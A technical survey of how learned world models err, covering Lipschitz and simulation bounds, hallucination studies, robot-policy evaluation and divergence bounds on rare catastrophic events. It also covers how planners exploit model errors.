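The simulation lemma is useless for a model that puts everything 1 centimetre too far along, because its one-step total variation can be 1. Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, use the Wasserstein distance instead. Let Δ be the largest one-step error, and let K be the most by which the dynamics can amplify a small difference. Two states a distance d apart then lead, under the same action, to outcomes at most K·d apart. After n steps, the error W_n consists of one new error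 and the amplified old one:

W_n ≤ Δ + K·W_(n−1) ≤ Δ·(1 + K + K² + … + K^(n−1))

With Δ = 1 centimetre, the error after 50 steps is at most 10 centimetres if K = 0.9, 50 centimetres if K = 1, and 11.6 metres if K = 1.1.

If the reward changes by at most L per metre, the error in value is at most

γLΔ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γK))

The derivation requires γK to be below 1, so for γ = 0.99 the formula gives no limit once K reaches about 1.01. With the same γ, Δ = 1 centimetre and L = 0.1, the limit is 0.9 when K = 0.9 and 9.9 when K = 1. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a limit with the same two factors in the denominator, but its amplification factor also depends on the policy.

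Robots that handle objects often violate this condition. A gripper that closes a few millimetres too far to one side may drop a cup it would otherwise have lifted, so K is very large at that point. The theorem permits using the model's K if it is smaller than reality's, but a model smooth enough to have a small K cannot follow the sudden change from lifting to dropping. Its predictions near that change must be far off, which makes Δ large.

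### When a more accurate model gives a more accurate cost

In *Robustness to Approximations and Model Learning in MDPs and POMDPs*, Kara and Yüksel study whether, as a sequence of models approaches reality, the lowest cost a controller can achieve in the model approaches the lowest cost it can achieve in reality. The answer depends on the kind of convergence. Weak convergence requires only that the average of every bounded, continuous function approach its true value, so it allows the model's predictions to be displaced by a shrinking distance. Convergence in total variation is stricter.

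In one of their examples, the models converge weakly to the real system, but their minimum losses do not converge to the true one. The real state starts at 1 and jumps at random between 1 and −1 forever. From any other position, it would move to 0 and stay there. Model number n is correct except that its jumps end 1/n short, at 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n. The controller gets no useful observations, and its loss at each step is the squared distance between the state and its guess. In the real system, its best guess after the first step is 0, which gives a loss of 1 every time. In the model, the state lands just short of ±1 and moves to 0 one step later, after which guessing 0 gives no loss. With a discount of 0.99, the true minimum total loss is 99, while the model's approaches 0.99 as n grows. The one-step Wasserstein error is only 1/n, but K is unbounded because the states 1 and 1 − 1/n have completely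 different futures.

Weak convergence is enough if a few further conditions hold:

- the model's predictions converge even when the state and action vary slightly along the sequence;
- the real dynamics respond continuously to the state and action;
- the cost is bounded and continuous, and the set of possible actions is closed and bounded.

A controller that sees the state only through sensors also needs the distribution of sensor readings to change continuously, in total variation, as the state changes. If the model converges in total variation, the cost is allowed to jump from one state to the next, as it does when a robot touches a shelf. The convergence must still hold when the action changes along with the model. In another of their examples, the prediction for each fixed action converges in total variation, but every model in the sequence still mispredicts the outcome of some action.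 The controller chooses that action and expects a cost of 1.10 per step, but the lowest cost it can actually achieve is 1.42.

For continuous states, frequencies counted from recorded data usually converge only weakly. With finitely many states and actions, they converge in total variation if training visits every state-action pair infinitely often. Real training data fall far short of this, and the theorems don't give the size of the error for a finite data set.

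### Where trained models hallucinate

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a 350-million-parameter model, based largely on the design of Dreamer 4, on 200 simulated control tasks. Their full data set has 427 hours of video from 210 tasks, ten of which they held out of the initial training. The footage is very unevenly spread across the 210 tasks. The 20 tasks with the most footage supply 26 per cent of the frames, and the 20 with the least supply 0.7 per cent.

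A rollout can look right but depart from the true dynamics in at least three ways. The part of the network that compresses images may replace an unfamiliar maze with the walls of one it saw in training, before prediction begins. The model may ignore the action and show a plausible future that would follow from a different action. The rollout may also contain an impossible event, such as the ball in Pong teleporting back into play after a point. Maps of four tasks show that the errors are concentrated in states that are rare in the training data, especially at the edges of the region the data cover.

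The study also tested three warning signals that don't require comparing the rollout with the real future. The first is how much a predicted state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The second is how much the prediction shifts during the last sampling steps, and the third is how much it varies between random seeds. On 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.8 in magnitude with the rollout's image error. All three predicted failures better than the number of training frames for the task did. The number of frames is therefore a rather poor measure of coverage, since thousands of them may show nearly the same thing.

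The strongest evidence that data coverage matters comes from changing the data. On the ten unseen tasks, the original model's rollouts were 12.4 decibels worse than simply repeating the last real frame, which means roughly 17 times the squared error. Fine-tuning on 50 recorded episodes per task made them better than repetition, but the benefit depended on what the episodes contained:

| Source of the 50 episodes | Gain over repeating the last frame | Error with shuffled actions, relative to correct ones |
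|---|---|---|
| No actions at all | 0.7 dB | 1.55 |
| Random actions | 2.7 dB | 2.00 |
| Expert policy | 2.8 dB | 2.04 |
| People playing | 3.9 dB | 2.42 |

The last column shows how much the model relies on the action, since a model that ignored it would score 1. People playing freely visited more varied situations than an expert who always does the task well. Coverage is clearly a major cause of hallucination. Hansen and Wang go further and conclude that hallucination is inherently a matter of coverage, but their experiments tested only one design at one size, and only on simulated tasks.

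Hallucinations also seem to be common in video models of robots. In *HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), people judged 50 short generated clips of a robot arm at work and marked 18 as hallucinated.

### Errors concentrate in a few places and moments

Alrasheed and colleagues studied where errors appear in a world model's predicted images. Their model represents a scene as 196 patches and predicts how an agent moves through a maze or past a wall. In single-step predictions, the 20 per cent of patches that looked most suspicious contained about a third of the error, so much of the error was spread thinly across the rest of the image. Deep into a rollout, the most suspicious 20 per cent contained over 80 per cent of the error. In one rollout, the agent had drifted by step 17 into a part of the maze that it never visits in reality, while the rest of the image still looked plausible.

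Errors in the predicted return (the discounted total of rewards in a rollout) are concentrated in time. In *Events, Not Pixels*, Liu and Tang (2026) gave world models of Atari games the first frames of a real recording and the actions that followed, and had the models generate 60 steps. A separate network, trained on real frames, read the score and the end of the game from each pair of consecutive frames. Liu and Tang then replaced selected generated pairs with the real ones and measured how much this reduced the error in the return.

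Replacing the few pairs around real rewards and endings removed a median of 70 per cent of the error across the 44 combinations of model and game that passed reliability checks. Replacing the same number of random pairs removed 17 per cent. For one model of Freeway, a game about crossing a road, replacing an average of 2.8 of every 60 steps removed 69 per cent of the error.

These errors did not show up in image quality. Frames with rewards or endings had slightly less pixel error than other frames, with a median ratio of 0.85. Replacing the frames with the largest pixel error removed only 15 per cent of the error in the return, less than replacing frames at random. A missing point may change only a handful of pixels. This also limits Hansen and Wang's warning signals, because they tested most of their predictions against image error. A model that leaves out a reward with high confidence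 could make the same error for every random seed without triggering a warning.

In Freeway, a deterministic model trained on squared error reproduced 9 per cent of the rewards at the right step. This rose to only 15 per cent when Liu and Tang allowed a timing error of eight steps, so most of the missed rewards were absent, not just late. A diffusion model reproduced 94 per cent. The same diffusion network reproduced 95 per cent when they trained it to make a single prediction with squared error, which favours averaging over possible futures. The improvement in this game therefore came from the network's design and not from random sampling.

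Of the 44 combinations, 33 had most of their error at real events, 5 had most of it elsewhere and 6 were unclear. One exception was in Boxing, where a model predicted an average return of 6.67 when the true figure was 2.31. Most of the excess came from moments when neither player had scored in the real game.

This concentration of errors also makes the simulation lemma less useful. If a model predicts the motion of a robot's arm almost perfectly but is always wrong about whether the arm grips the object, its largest one-step error is 1. The version of the lemma that uses the average error doesn't help much either, because a robot meant to pick things up reaches the gripping step in every trial.

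### Do simulated trials overstate a robot's success?

Developers increasingly run robot policies inside world models to estimate how often the policies would succeed. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025), in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, found that their model ranked policies in the right order and imitated arm movements well, but had difficulty simulating how objects respond. A model can rank policies correctly and still greatly overstate their success rates. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) uses the correlation between real and simulated success rates as its main target, but this correlation can also miss overstatement. If three policies succeed in 10, 20 and 30 per cent of real trials but 50, 60 and 70 per cent of simulated ones, the correlation is a perfect 1.

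Two tests that compare the success rates themselves found overstatement. *DreamTrue* (2026) replayed 240 action sequences from four policies on three two-armed tasks and compared the generated videos with a physics simulator. The line fitted to the baseline models' results was

predicted success = 0.919 × true success + 0.087

A policy that never succeeded would therefore appear to succeed almost 9 per cent of the time, while a very good policy's success rate would be about right. The overestimate came from videos in which the robot completed the task after a failed grasp. *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) compared two world models with a real robot and found that the tasks were easier in both models. The test had only five real and eleven simulated trials for each task and policy, so it is weak evidence about the size of the effect.

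World models can also miss the conditions under which a policy stops working. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven world models with a physics simulator on 20 two-armed tasks, using five policies and 50 trials per policy and task. Across policies, the correlation between success rates in the model and in the simulator ranged from −0.31 to 0.60. The correlation between two runs of the simulator was 0.94.

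They then chose 60 pairs of similar scenes in which a small difference in an object's position, angle or size changed a policy's success rate by at least 30 percentage points. The seven models made 420 predictions for these pairs, and 400 understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced the real success rate from 100 per cent to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 points. Because the researchers selected pairs with large changes, even a model that guessed at random would usually understate them. The result shows that world models miss many of the abrupt failures a safety tester would look for, but not that they understate every effect.

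A model may predict roughly the right number of failures but get their cause wrong. When arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66 per cent of reference trials and failed while placing it in 16 per cent. In one world model the figures were 6 and 46 per cent. An engineer who relied on that model would try to improve the policy's placing, although most of its failures came from grasping.

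Some newer models do much better. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) presents a world model that also learns how attempts fail. Its estimated success rates for six policies, each with 90 real sessions, had a correlation of 0.983 with the real rates. This test was easier than the one Zhang and colleagues ran, because the model replayed recorded actions, while in their test the policy chose each action based on the model's last prediction. The model in *DreamTrue*, which was also trained on what would have happened under other actions, overstated success by only 0.4 points on average. Its estimates were still typically off by 7 points, compared with 13 for the baseline.

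### The errors that world models mainly make

In the games and robot tasks, the most damaging error is a dropped mode within a particular situation. After a specific grasp or movement, the model gives the real outcome far too little probability, even though it has seen cups fall and points scored, and its overall distribution includes both. The missing probability often goes to invented outcomes, such as a cup that rises although the gripper never held it. When a model is used to predict hazards, missing a real failure is more dangerous than inventing an outcome.

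Small displacements are probably the main error where data are plentiful, which would fit the thinly spread one-step errors in the maze model. They become serious when they carry a rollout across a boundary, such as the one between gripping an object and missing it, or into states that the data hardly cover. The evidence that models predict rare events too seldom comes mainly from deterministic weather models, because the robot studies have too few trials to measure such events. Only deterministic world models are certain to give some possible outcomes a probability of exactly zero.

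The training data largely determine which outcomes are missing from a model's rollouts. A model trained mostly on successful demonstrations sees few failures, so its rollouts tend to show the task succeeding. A model trained on recordings with little variety in the actions learns to ignore the actions. Adding failed attempts directly addresses the first fault, and adding varied play addresses the second, whereas more footage of the same kind would do little for either. The problem is harder for driving, because crashes are rare and developers cannot collect more examples by having people crash on purpose.

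## What can be promised about a dangerous event

World models tend to leave out real failures, so an engineer who relies on one needs to know how large the true risk could be when the model's estimate is tiny. Suppose a world model of a factory robot gives the event A, in which the arm crushes a worker's hand, a probability of one in a billion per task. At a million tasks a day, that would mean about one accident every three years. An engineer who knows the distance between the true distribution p and the model's distribution q can calculate an upper bound on the true probability p(A). Depending on the distance, that bound may be one in a hundred million or almost one in ten.

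### A catastrophe at one in a billion

We can sort all outcomes into two bins, A and everything else, and write x for p(A) and a for q(A). Merging outcomes never increases total variation, KL or a Rényi divergence, so any upper limit on one of these between p and q also holds between the two-outcome distributions (x, 1 − x) and (a, 1 − a).

By definition, a total variation of 0.01 allows x to be as high as 1 per cent.

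A forward KL of at most 0.1 nats requires

x ln(x/a) + (1 − x) ln((1 − x)/(1 − a)) ≤ 0.1

When a is one in a billion, the largest true probability x that fits is 0.0068, which is 6.8 million times the model's. The logarithm of that ratio is only 15.7, and multiplying it by 0.0068 gives 0.107. The second term subtracts 0.007, leaving 0.100.

The reverse KL swaps x and a. The term for A is now weighted by a, which is a billionth, so it contributes almost nothing. The other term gives −ln(1 − x) ≤ 0.1, so x can be as high as 1 − e^(−0.1), or 9.5 per cent. This limit would be the same if the model gave A zero probability.

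The second moment of the ratio is the average of (p/q)² over the model's own samples. It equals 1 for a perfect model. If it is at most 2, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

p(A) ≤ √(2·q(A)) = 0.000045

or 0.0045 per cent. The exact calculation with two bins lowers this to 0.0032 per cent. Finally, if p/q is at most 10 for every outcome, then adding up the outcomes in A shows that p(A) is at most 10·q(A), one in a hundred million.

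| What the engineer knows | Highest possible p(A) | Accidents at a million tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation at most 0.01 | 1% | 10,000 a day |
| Forward KL at most 0.1 | 0.68% | 6,800 a day |
| Reverse KL at most 0.1 | 9.5% | 95,000 a day |
| Second moment of p/q at most 2 | 0.0032% | 32 a day |
| Largest p/q at most 10 | 0.000001% | one in 100 days |

For the KL and Rényi divergences, Blanchet and Murthy describe the true distribution that reaches the ceiling. It multiplies the model's probabilities by a large constant inside A and by a constant slightly below 1 everywhere else. Most models will be far from this worst case because they spread their errors over many outcomes. But a model that has dropped a mode has an error of exactly this shape, and the engineer can't rule that out from the distance alone.

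A lower model estimate q(A) reduces the upper bound on p(A) surprisingly little. If q(A) fell from one in a billion to one in a billion billion, the bound under forward KL would fall only from 0.68 to 0.29 per cent, and the bounds under total variation and reverse KL would hardly move. With q(A) at one in a billion, the engineer would need a forward KL below 0.000000014 nats to promise that p(A) is at most ten times q(A). Held-out log-likelihood cannot establish this because it determines forward KL only up to an unknown constant.

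### Displaced outcomes

Wasserstein distance needs a different argument because it measures how far outcomes move. Pair each real outcome X with a model outcome Y so that the average distance between them is W. If X is in A, then either Y is within some distance δ of A, or X and Y are more than δ apart. By Markov's inequality, the second case has a probability of at most W/δ. Therefore

p(A) ≤ q(A widened by δ) + W/δ

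Suppose that a mobile robot's stopping position in the model follows a bell curve around a line, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, and that a shelf stands 60 centimetres past the line. The model's probability of a collision is again one in a billion. Suppose also that W is 1 millimetre. With δ = 26 centimetres, the widened event covers every stop more than 34 centimetres past the line. Its probability in the model is 0.03 per cent, and W/δ adds 0.38 per cent. The resulting bound is about 0.42 per cent, and no other value of δ gives a lower one. The exact worst case is 0.34 per cent. In that case, the true distribution is the model's distribution with the stops closest to the shelf moved the remaining 30 centimetres or so to reach it.

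A limit on the average displacement therefore cannot guarantee a collision probability of one in a billion at this scale. Even with a δ of 1 metre, W would have to be below a nanometre. A limit on the largest displacement is far more useful. If no stop is more than 1 millimetre out of place, the W/δ term disappears, and the probability of a collision is at most about 1.05 in a billion.

### An actor that imitates a trusted policy

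Now let p describe expert operators who steer the factory arm and crush a hand once in a billion tasks, and let q be a network trained to imitate them. The engineer trusts p(A) and wants an upper bound on q(A). Total variation and Wasserstein distance give the same bounds as before because they are symmetric in p and q. For the other measures, the relevant ratio is now q/p, and the two KLs swap roles. A reverse KL of 0.1 limits q(A) to 0.68 per cent, whereas a forward KL of 0.1 allows it to reach 9.5 per cent.

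Maximum-likelihood training minimises the forward KL, so for an actor it gives only the weaker of the two guarantees. A simple mixture reaches the ceiling: a network could behave exactly like the operators 90.5 per cent of the time and crush a hand the other 9.5 per cent, and its log-likelihood on recorded operator behaviour would be only 0.1 nats below perfect. The same reasoning applies to the white-noise mixture of Theis and colleagues.

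KL adds up over steps, so the guarantee is weaker for long tasks. A forward KL of 0.001 per step comes to 1 nat over 1,000 steps, which allows a catastrophe in up to 63 per cent of tasks. The same total of reverse KL allows a catastrophe in up to 5.9 per cent.

To measure the reverse KL, developers have to sample the actor's behaviour and look up how likely the trusted policy was to do the same. They can do this if the trusted policy is a program that outputs probabilities, such as another language model, but no one can look up the probability that a human operator would have made a particular movement. A classifier can estimate q/p from samples, but it has difficulty with rare outcomes. Developers could instead count accidents directly, but they would need three billion tasks without an accident to show with 95 per cent confidence that q(A) is below one in a billion.

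### Why rare events call for Rényi divergences

For rare events, what matters is the relative error. Probabilities of one in a billion and one in a million are almost equal in absolute terms, but one means a thousand times as many accidents as the other. Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013), in *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, argue that KL suits ordinary averages and fails here for this reason. They prove a family of inequalities from which one can bound the probability of any event:

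p(A) ≤ (e^D · q(A))^((α−1)/α)

where D is the Rényi divergence of p from q at order α. At order 2, e^D is the second moment of p/q, and the formula gives the square-root bound used above. At infinite order it gives the bound from the largest ratio. As α falls towards 1, the exponent goes to zero and the formula gives no limit at all.

The same divergence sets a much lower ceiling at a higher order. If D is ln 2, the ceiling for the one-in-a-billion event is 45 in a million at order 2, 0.11 in a million at order 5 and 0.015 in a million at order 10.

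The advantage of a Rényi bound over a KL bound grows with the size of the system. Suppose a system has n independent components, the model gives the system's failure a probability of e^(−n), and each component's order-2 divergence is 0.1. Rényi divergences add up over independent components, so the total is 0.1·n and the ceiling is e^(−0.45n). With 46 components, the model's probability is about 10⁻²⁰ and the ceiling is one in a billion. If the engineer knew only that the forward KL was 0.1 per component, the ceiling would be 11 per cent for 46 components and above 10 per cent for any number. *Robust bounds and optimization at the large deviations scale for queueing models* (Atar, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2020) uses this property to carry estimates from simple models of queues over to realistic ones that are too complicated to solve.

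Dupuis, Katsoulakis and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence*, choose the order that gives the lowest ceiling for the event in question. To see how much this can help, suppose the stopping robot's true distribution is also a bell curve centred on the line, but the model's standard deviation is nine tenths of the true one. The true probability of hitting the shelf is then 33 in a billion.

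| Information used | Ceiling on the probability of a collision |
|---|---|
| Forward KL (0.012 nats) | 930,000 in a billion |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 32,000 in a billion |
| Rényi divergence of the best order (about 5.15) | 72 in a billion |

The best order gives a ceiling only about twice the truth. The largest ratio gives none, because it is infinite here.

Dupuis and colleagues show, however, that the inequality allows p(A) to be anything up to 1 once the forward KL exceeds −ln q(A), which is 20.7 nats when q(A) is one in a billion. A long rollout could accumulate that much KL even if each step's error looked small.

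They also bound how fast the logarithm of a rare event's probability changes with one of the model's parameters. For the stopping robot, the logarithm of the collision probability changes at a rate of 6.2 per standard deviation of shift in the average stopping point. Their method gives an upper limit of 6.4, while the classical Cramér–Rao inequality gives about 32,000. So if the model has the right form and its only error is that the average stopping point is off by 1 centimetre, the collision probability is wrong by a factor of roughly 1.9. The result is less helpful for a neural network, whose error rarely comes from a single wrong parameter.

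### What the engineer must know about the tail

To use these inequalities, the engineer must assume that the divergence is finite, which depends on outcomes too rare to observe. A formula quoted by Atar and colleagues implies that, for two normal distributions with the same mean, the order-2 divergence is infinite once the true variance is at least twice the model's. The guarantee is therefore lost if the true standard deviation is about 41 per cent larger than the model's. If the true distribution has a power-law tail and the model's distribution is normal, the divergence is infinite at every order above 1.

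Samples from the model cannot establish whether the second moment of p/q is small. Suppose an outcome has a true probability of one in a million and a model probability of one in a trillion. This outcome adds 1 to the second moment, which can double it, but a billion samples from the model would almost certainly not include it.

Birrell and colleagues suggest that engineers state their assumption openly, as the design of a stress test. Rényi divergences depend only on how often p/q, the ratio of true to model probability, exceeds each level r among the model's samples, so an engineer can specify how quickly that share falls as r rises. Suppose the model gives repair times an exponential distribution with a mean of one hour, and the dangerous event is a repair of more than 20.7 hours. The model gives this event a probability of one in a billion. If the share of samples with a ratio above r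 is (0.9/r)¹⁰, the best Rényi bound puts the event's true probability at no more than 11 in a billion. In one true distribution that fits the assumption, repairs take 11 per cent longer on average and the event has a probability of 7.9 in a billion.

The guarantee is close to the truth, but it depends almost entirely on the assumed curve. In this example, the ratio is above 3 for only six in a million of the model's samples, and it reaches 7 at about the point where the dangerous event begins. Nobody could check the curve that far out by sampling, so it would need support from physics or from experience with similar systems. Older methods require a maximum ratio instead. Birrell and colleagues consider this unrealistic in many cases because the true tail must then fall at least as fast as the model's. For common events, they find that KL-based bounds are often tighter, and they recommend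 computing both bounds and using the lower.

A more modest approach is to estimate how often a large ratio occurs among real outcomes. If C is the share of real outcomes whose ratio exceeds N, then

p(A) ≤ N·q(A) + C

The first term covers outcomes in A with a ratio of at most N, and the second covers the rest. With N = 1,000 and C = 0.000001, the one-in-a-billion event has a true probability of at most two in a million. Three million real examples, none with a ratio above 1,000, would support that value of C with 95 per cent confidence if the estimated ratios could be trusted.

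*The Coverage Principle* (2025), a theoretical paper on language models, gives some reason to expect C to be small after maximum-likelihood training. It proves that training can achieve good coverage (a small C) even when the cross-entropy, which is the forward KL plus a constant, is too large to guarantee anything. Roughly, the bound on C does not grow with the length of the text, unlike a bound on the KL. But it contains a term that falls only as 1/ln N, so raising N from 10 to a million divides that term by six. This is encouraging for predicting moderately rare events, but the term falls much too slowly for one-in-a-billion events.

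### When likelihood training does secure valid outputs

Forward KL gives an actor a weaker guarantee, but it can still be enough if training makes the KL extremely small. Rittler and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Distribution Learning with Valid Outputs Beyond the Worst-Case*, prove this for models that must not produce invalid outputs, such as ungrammatical sentences or code that doesn't compile. They assume that every training example is valid and that training selects the highest-likelihood model from a finite set that includes the true distribution.

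A short calculation shows why validity follows. Let q be a candidate that produces invalid outputs with probability ε. Since real examples are all valid, q has at most 1 − ε of its probability left for outcomes that really occur. The average of q(x)/p(x) over real examples is therefore at most 1 − ε. For n independent examples, the product of these ratios has an average of at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). Training can prefer q to the truth only if the product is at least 1, and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is below e^(−εn). With M candidates, the chance that any such model wins is below M·e^(−εn). To make it at most 1 per cent, it is enough to have

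n = (ln M + 4.6)/ε

examples. With a million candidates, this is about 18,400 examples for an invalid share of one in a thousand, and 18.4 billion for one in a billion.

The number of examples needed grows as 1/ε. An argument based on total variation would suggest 1/ε², because estimating a distribution to within ε in total variation generally takes that many. Rittler and Chaudhuri also show that no method that must pick one of the candidate models can do better than 1/ε in the worst case. With 1/(8ε) examples or fewer, any such method has, on some problem, at least a one-in-four chance of choosing a model whose invalid share exceeds ε. If ε is one in a billion, 125 million examples are not enough to rule this out.

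These assumptions are hard to meet for the systems that matter most. A network with a billion 16-bit parameters has 2^(16 billion) possible settings, so the formula requires about 11 trillion examples even for an invalid share of one in a thousand. Real networks probably need far fewer, but this counting argument gives no guarantee with fewer. Also, probably no setting of the network matches the true distribution exactly. And if "invalid" means harmful, the training data often contain invalid examples, since recordings of human drivers include crashes and text from the web includes dangerous instructions. The result fits best where a program can remove every invalid example before training, as a compiler can for syntax errors.

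When none of the candidate models matches the true distribution, maximising likelihood may select one that often produces invalid outputs. According to earlier work that Rittler and Chaudhuri summarise, finding a good valid model among the candidates can then require an enormous number of validity checks, each with someone labelling an output. Rittler and Chaudhuri instead train the model first, then use real examples and labelled samples from the model to train a classifier that separates valid outputs from invalid ones. The system discards any output the classifier rejects.

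If the classifier can represent the true boundary between valid and invalid outputs, the number of labels required grows roughly as 1/ε, where ε is the invalid share allowed among the outputs it keeps. If only a tenth of the model's outputs are valid, ten times as many labels are required, because discarding the rest makes the remaining mistakes ten times as common among those kept. Such a filter is practical for an invalid share of one in a thousand, but one in a billion would take billions of labels.

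### Guarantees over a set of models

Engineers who don't trust a single model can use robust optimisation to plan for a set of them. They consider every distribution within a chosen distance of q and judge each plan by its result under the worst one. If the true distribution is in the set, the plan's result under it will be no worse than that, so the choice of distance determines which errors the guarantee covers.

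Blanchet and Murthy use such sets to extrapolate from records of extreme events, as when a builder has 200 years of wind measurements and the skyscraper must withstand a wind that comes once in 1,000 years. If the model has a highest possible wind speed, then every distribution within a finite KL or Rényi divergence of it has the same limit. For instance, if the model rules out anything above 60 metres per second, no enlargement of the set will add a wind of 61. (This holds for divergences of p from q. A set based on the reverse KL or on total variation can include such winds.)

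In the warehouse robot example, model (c) gives the collision at 6 metres a probability of zero, but the true probability is 0.1 per cent. In a forward KL set of any size around that model, the worst-case probability of a collision is still zero, so the guarantee is false. A Wasserstein set with a radius of 1 centimetre includes the true distribution, because moving a thousandth of the probability by about 5 metres gives a Wasserstein distance of only half a centimetre. The worst distribution in that set moves a hundredth of the probability from the stop at 5 metres to the collision at 6, so collisions happen in no more than 1 per cent of stops. This bound is correct, though it is ten times the true probability.

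A KL set can also be too large, because however small it is, it contains the very heavy tails described earlier. The worst-case expected loss may then be infinite, and Blanchet and Murthy call such an analysis "neither useful nor interesting". So the same set may leave out the real hazard and include absurd ones. Raising the order of the divergence removes the absurd tails, but every distribution in the set still gives zero probability to any event that has zero probability under q.

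A guarantee for a world model must also specify whether the worst case applies once or at every step. If the true distribution can differ from the model by a total variation of 0.01 at each step, and the worst error occurs every time, the dangerous event could occur in a 100-step rollout with a probability of 63 per cent.

In infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, each of an agent's hypotheses is a set of distributions. A hypothesis can specify some regularities, such as how often a brake works, and leave open what the people nearby will do. An ordinary Bayesian agent instead spreads its belief over complete descriptions of the world, and the usual guarantees fail if none of them is true. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. Roughly, if the true world fits one of its hypotheses,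 the agent can learn to do at least about as well as that hypothesis guarantees. This is attractive for models that are always somewhat wrong, but someone still has to make the sets wide enough. A KL set around a learned q would exclude the same hazards as q, while a hypothesis that left human behaviour entirely open might make every useful action look dangerous.

### Which promises survive which errors

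The table below brings these results together for models that make one kind of error each. The symbols are:

- ε, the probability that the error puts in the wrong place;
- R, the largest density ratio, p/q;
- d, the greatest distance by which the model displaces any outcome.

Costs lie between 0 and 1 and, in the rows on displacement, change by at most L per metre. A rule has a margin if the robot more than satisfies it in the model or, for an actor, under the trusted policy. When a model omits outcomes, their probability is spread over the remaining outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. When a model adds false outcomes, the probability they receive is taken proportionally from the real ones.

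For an actor, ε refers to a single situation and can be large. If experts brake 99.9 per cent of the time when a child runs into the road, an imitator that never brakes there has an ε of 0.999, which makes the factor 1/(1 − ε) equal to 1,000.

| Use and error | Average cost | Rule with a margin | Rule without a margin | Rare catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor drops a mode | Wrong by at most ε | Up to ε more violations | Up to ε more violations | Could be as likely as ε |
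| Predictor thins the tail | Wrong by at most ε | Up to ε more violations | Up to ε more violations | At most R times as likely; if R is infinite, use a Rényi bound |
| Predictor rules outcomes out | Wrong by at most ε | Up to ε more violations | Up to ε more violations | Could be as likely as ε, even if q(A) is 0 |
| Predictor displaces outcomes | Wrong by at most L·d | Holds if the margin exceeds d | No promise | At most q(A widened by d) |
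| Predictor invents outcomes | Wrong by at most ε | At most 1/(1 − ε) times as many violations | At most 1/(1 − ε) times as many violations | At most 1/(1 − ε) times as likely |
| Actor drops a mode, thins the tail or rules outcomes out | Worse by at most ε | At most 1/(1 − ε) times as many violations | At most 1/(1 − ε) times as many violations | At most 1/(1 − ε) times as likely |
| Actor displaces outcomes | Worse by at most L·d | Holds if the margin exceeds d | No promise | At most p(A widened by d) |
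| Actor invents outcomes | Worse by at most ε | Up to ε more violations | Up to ε more violations | Could be as likely as ε |

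## What changes when an agent optimises against the model

Every guarantee in the table above assumes that people use the model in situations like those where testers measured its error. A planner breaks that assumption. It tries many actions in the model and keeps the one with the best predicted result, so it determines which of the model's predictions people rely on.

### How planners find a model's errors

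Suppose 1,000 plans are equally good, and the model's estimate of each plan's value has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The estimate for a randomly picked plan is right on average, but the estimate for the plan that scores highest is too high by 3.2 on average. This excess would be 1.5 with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million, so searching more plans makes the estimate for the chosen plan less reliable.

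Rare errors can matter even more. Suppose the model scores every plan correctly except one in a million, and these exceptions would wreck the robot but get the highest possible score. A planner that scores a million random plans has a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, which it will then choose. The model's average error would still be only about a millionth of the range of scores. Scoring a good plan too low does less damage, because the planner only passes over that plan. World models tend to leave out real failures. This is their most dangerous fault, because it makes plans look better than they are, and a planner favours those plans.

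*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) gives an example of how such an error survives training. One action leads to a region where every reward is negative, and the policy that collects the data almost never takes that action. The region therefore hardly affects the training loss, so the model can wrongly predict a reward of 20 there, while the usual route earns 1 per step. The best policy in the model then takes the rare action every time.

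### Evidence from learned world models

Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, measured this problem on small tasks such as pushing a block across a table. For each candidate action their planner generates a video, and it favours the actions whose videos end closest to the goal. They score decisions by regret, scaled so that the best available action has 0 and a random action averages 1. A limit on regret from earlier work by some of the same researchers is

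regret ≤ ε·‖w_best − w_planner‖ + (predicted value of the best action − predicted value of the planner's choice)

Here ε is the root-mean-square error of the model's predicted values on the training distribution, after removing any error that all actions share. The weight w is the probability that a policy takes an action divided by the probability that the recorded policy took it, and the norm is a root-mean-square over the recorded data. If the best action appears in one recording in 200 and the planner always takes the other action, the norm is about 14. With an error of 0.01, the regret could then be 0.14.

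The researchers turned this limit into a test of whether to trust a decision. In a simulated pushing task, 22 per cent of decisions passed, with an average regret of 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Image quality was not a useful test. The 22 per cent of decisions whose videos had the lowest pixel error had an average regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest.

More search helped only where the data covered the relevant actions. When 5 per cent of the recordings departed from the default action, scoring 128 candidates instead of 16 cut the standard model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30. When only 0.5 per cent did, regret went from 0.75 to 0.77.

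### Remedies for planners

Kim and colleagues also compared several remedies, averaged over four tasks:

| Remedy | Regret with 5% varied recordings | Regret with 25% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Learning a policy that stays near the recorded one (TD3+BC) | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Penalising uncertainty, one model | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Penalising uncertainty, ten models | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| Their own method, CURE | 0.18 | 0.11 |

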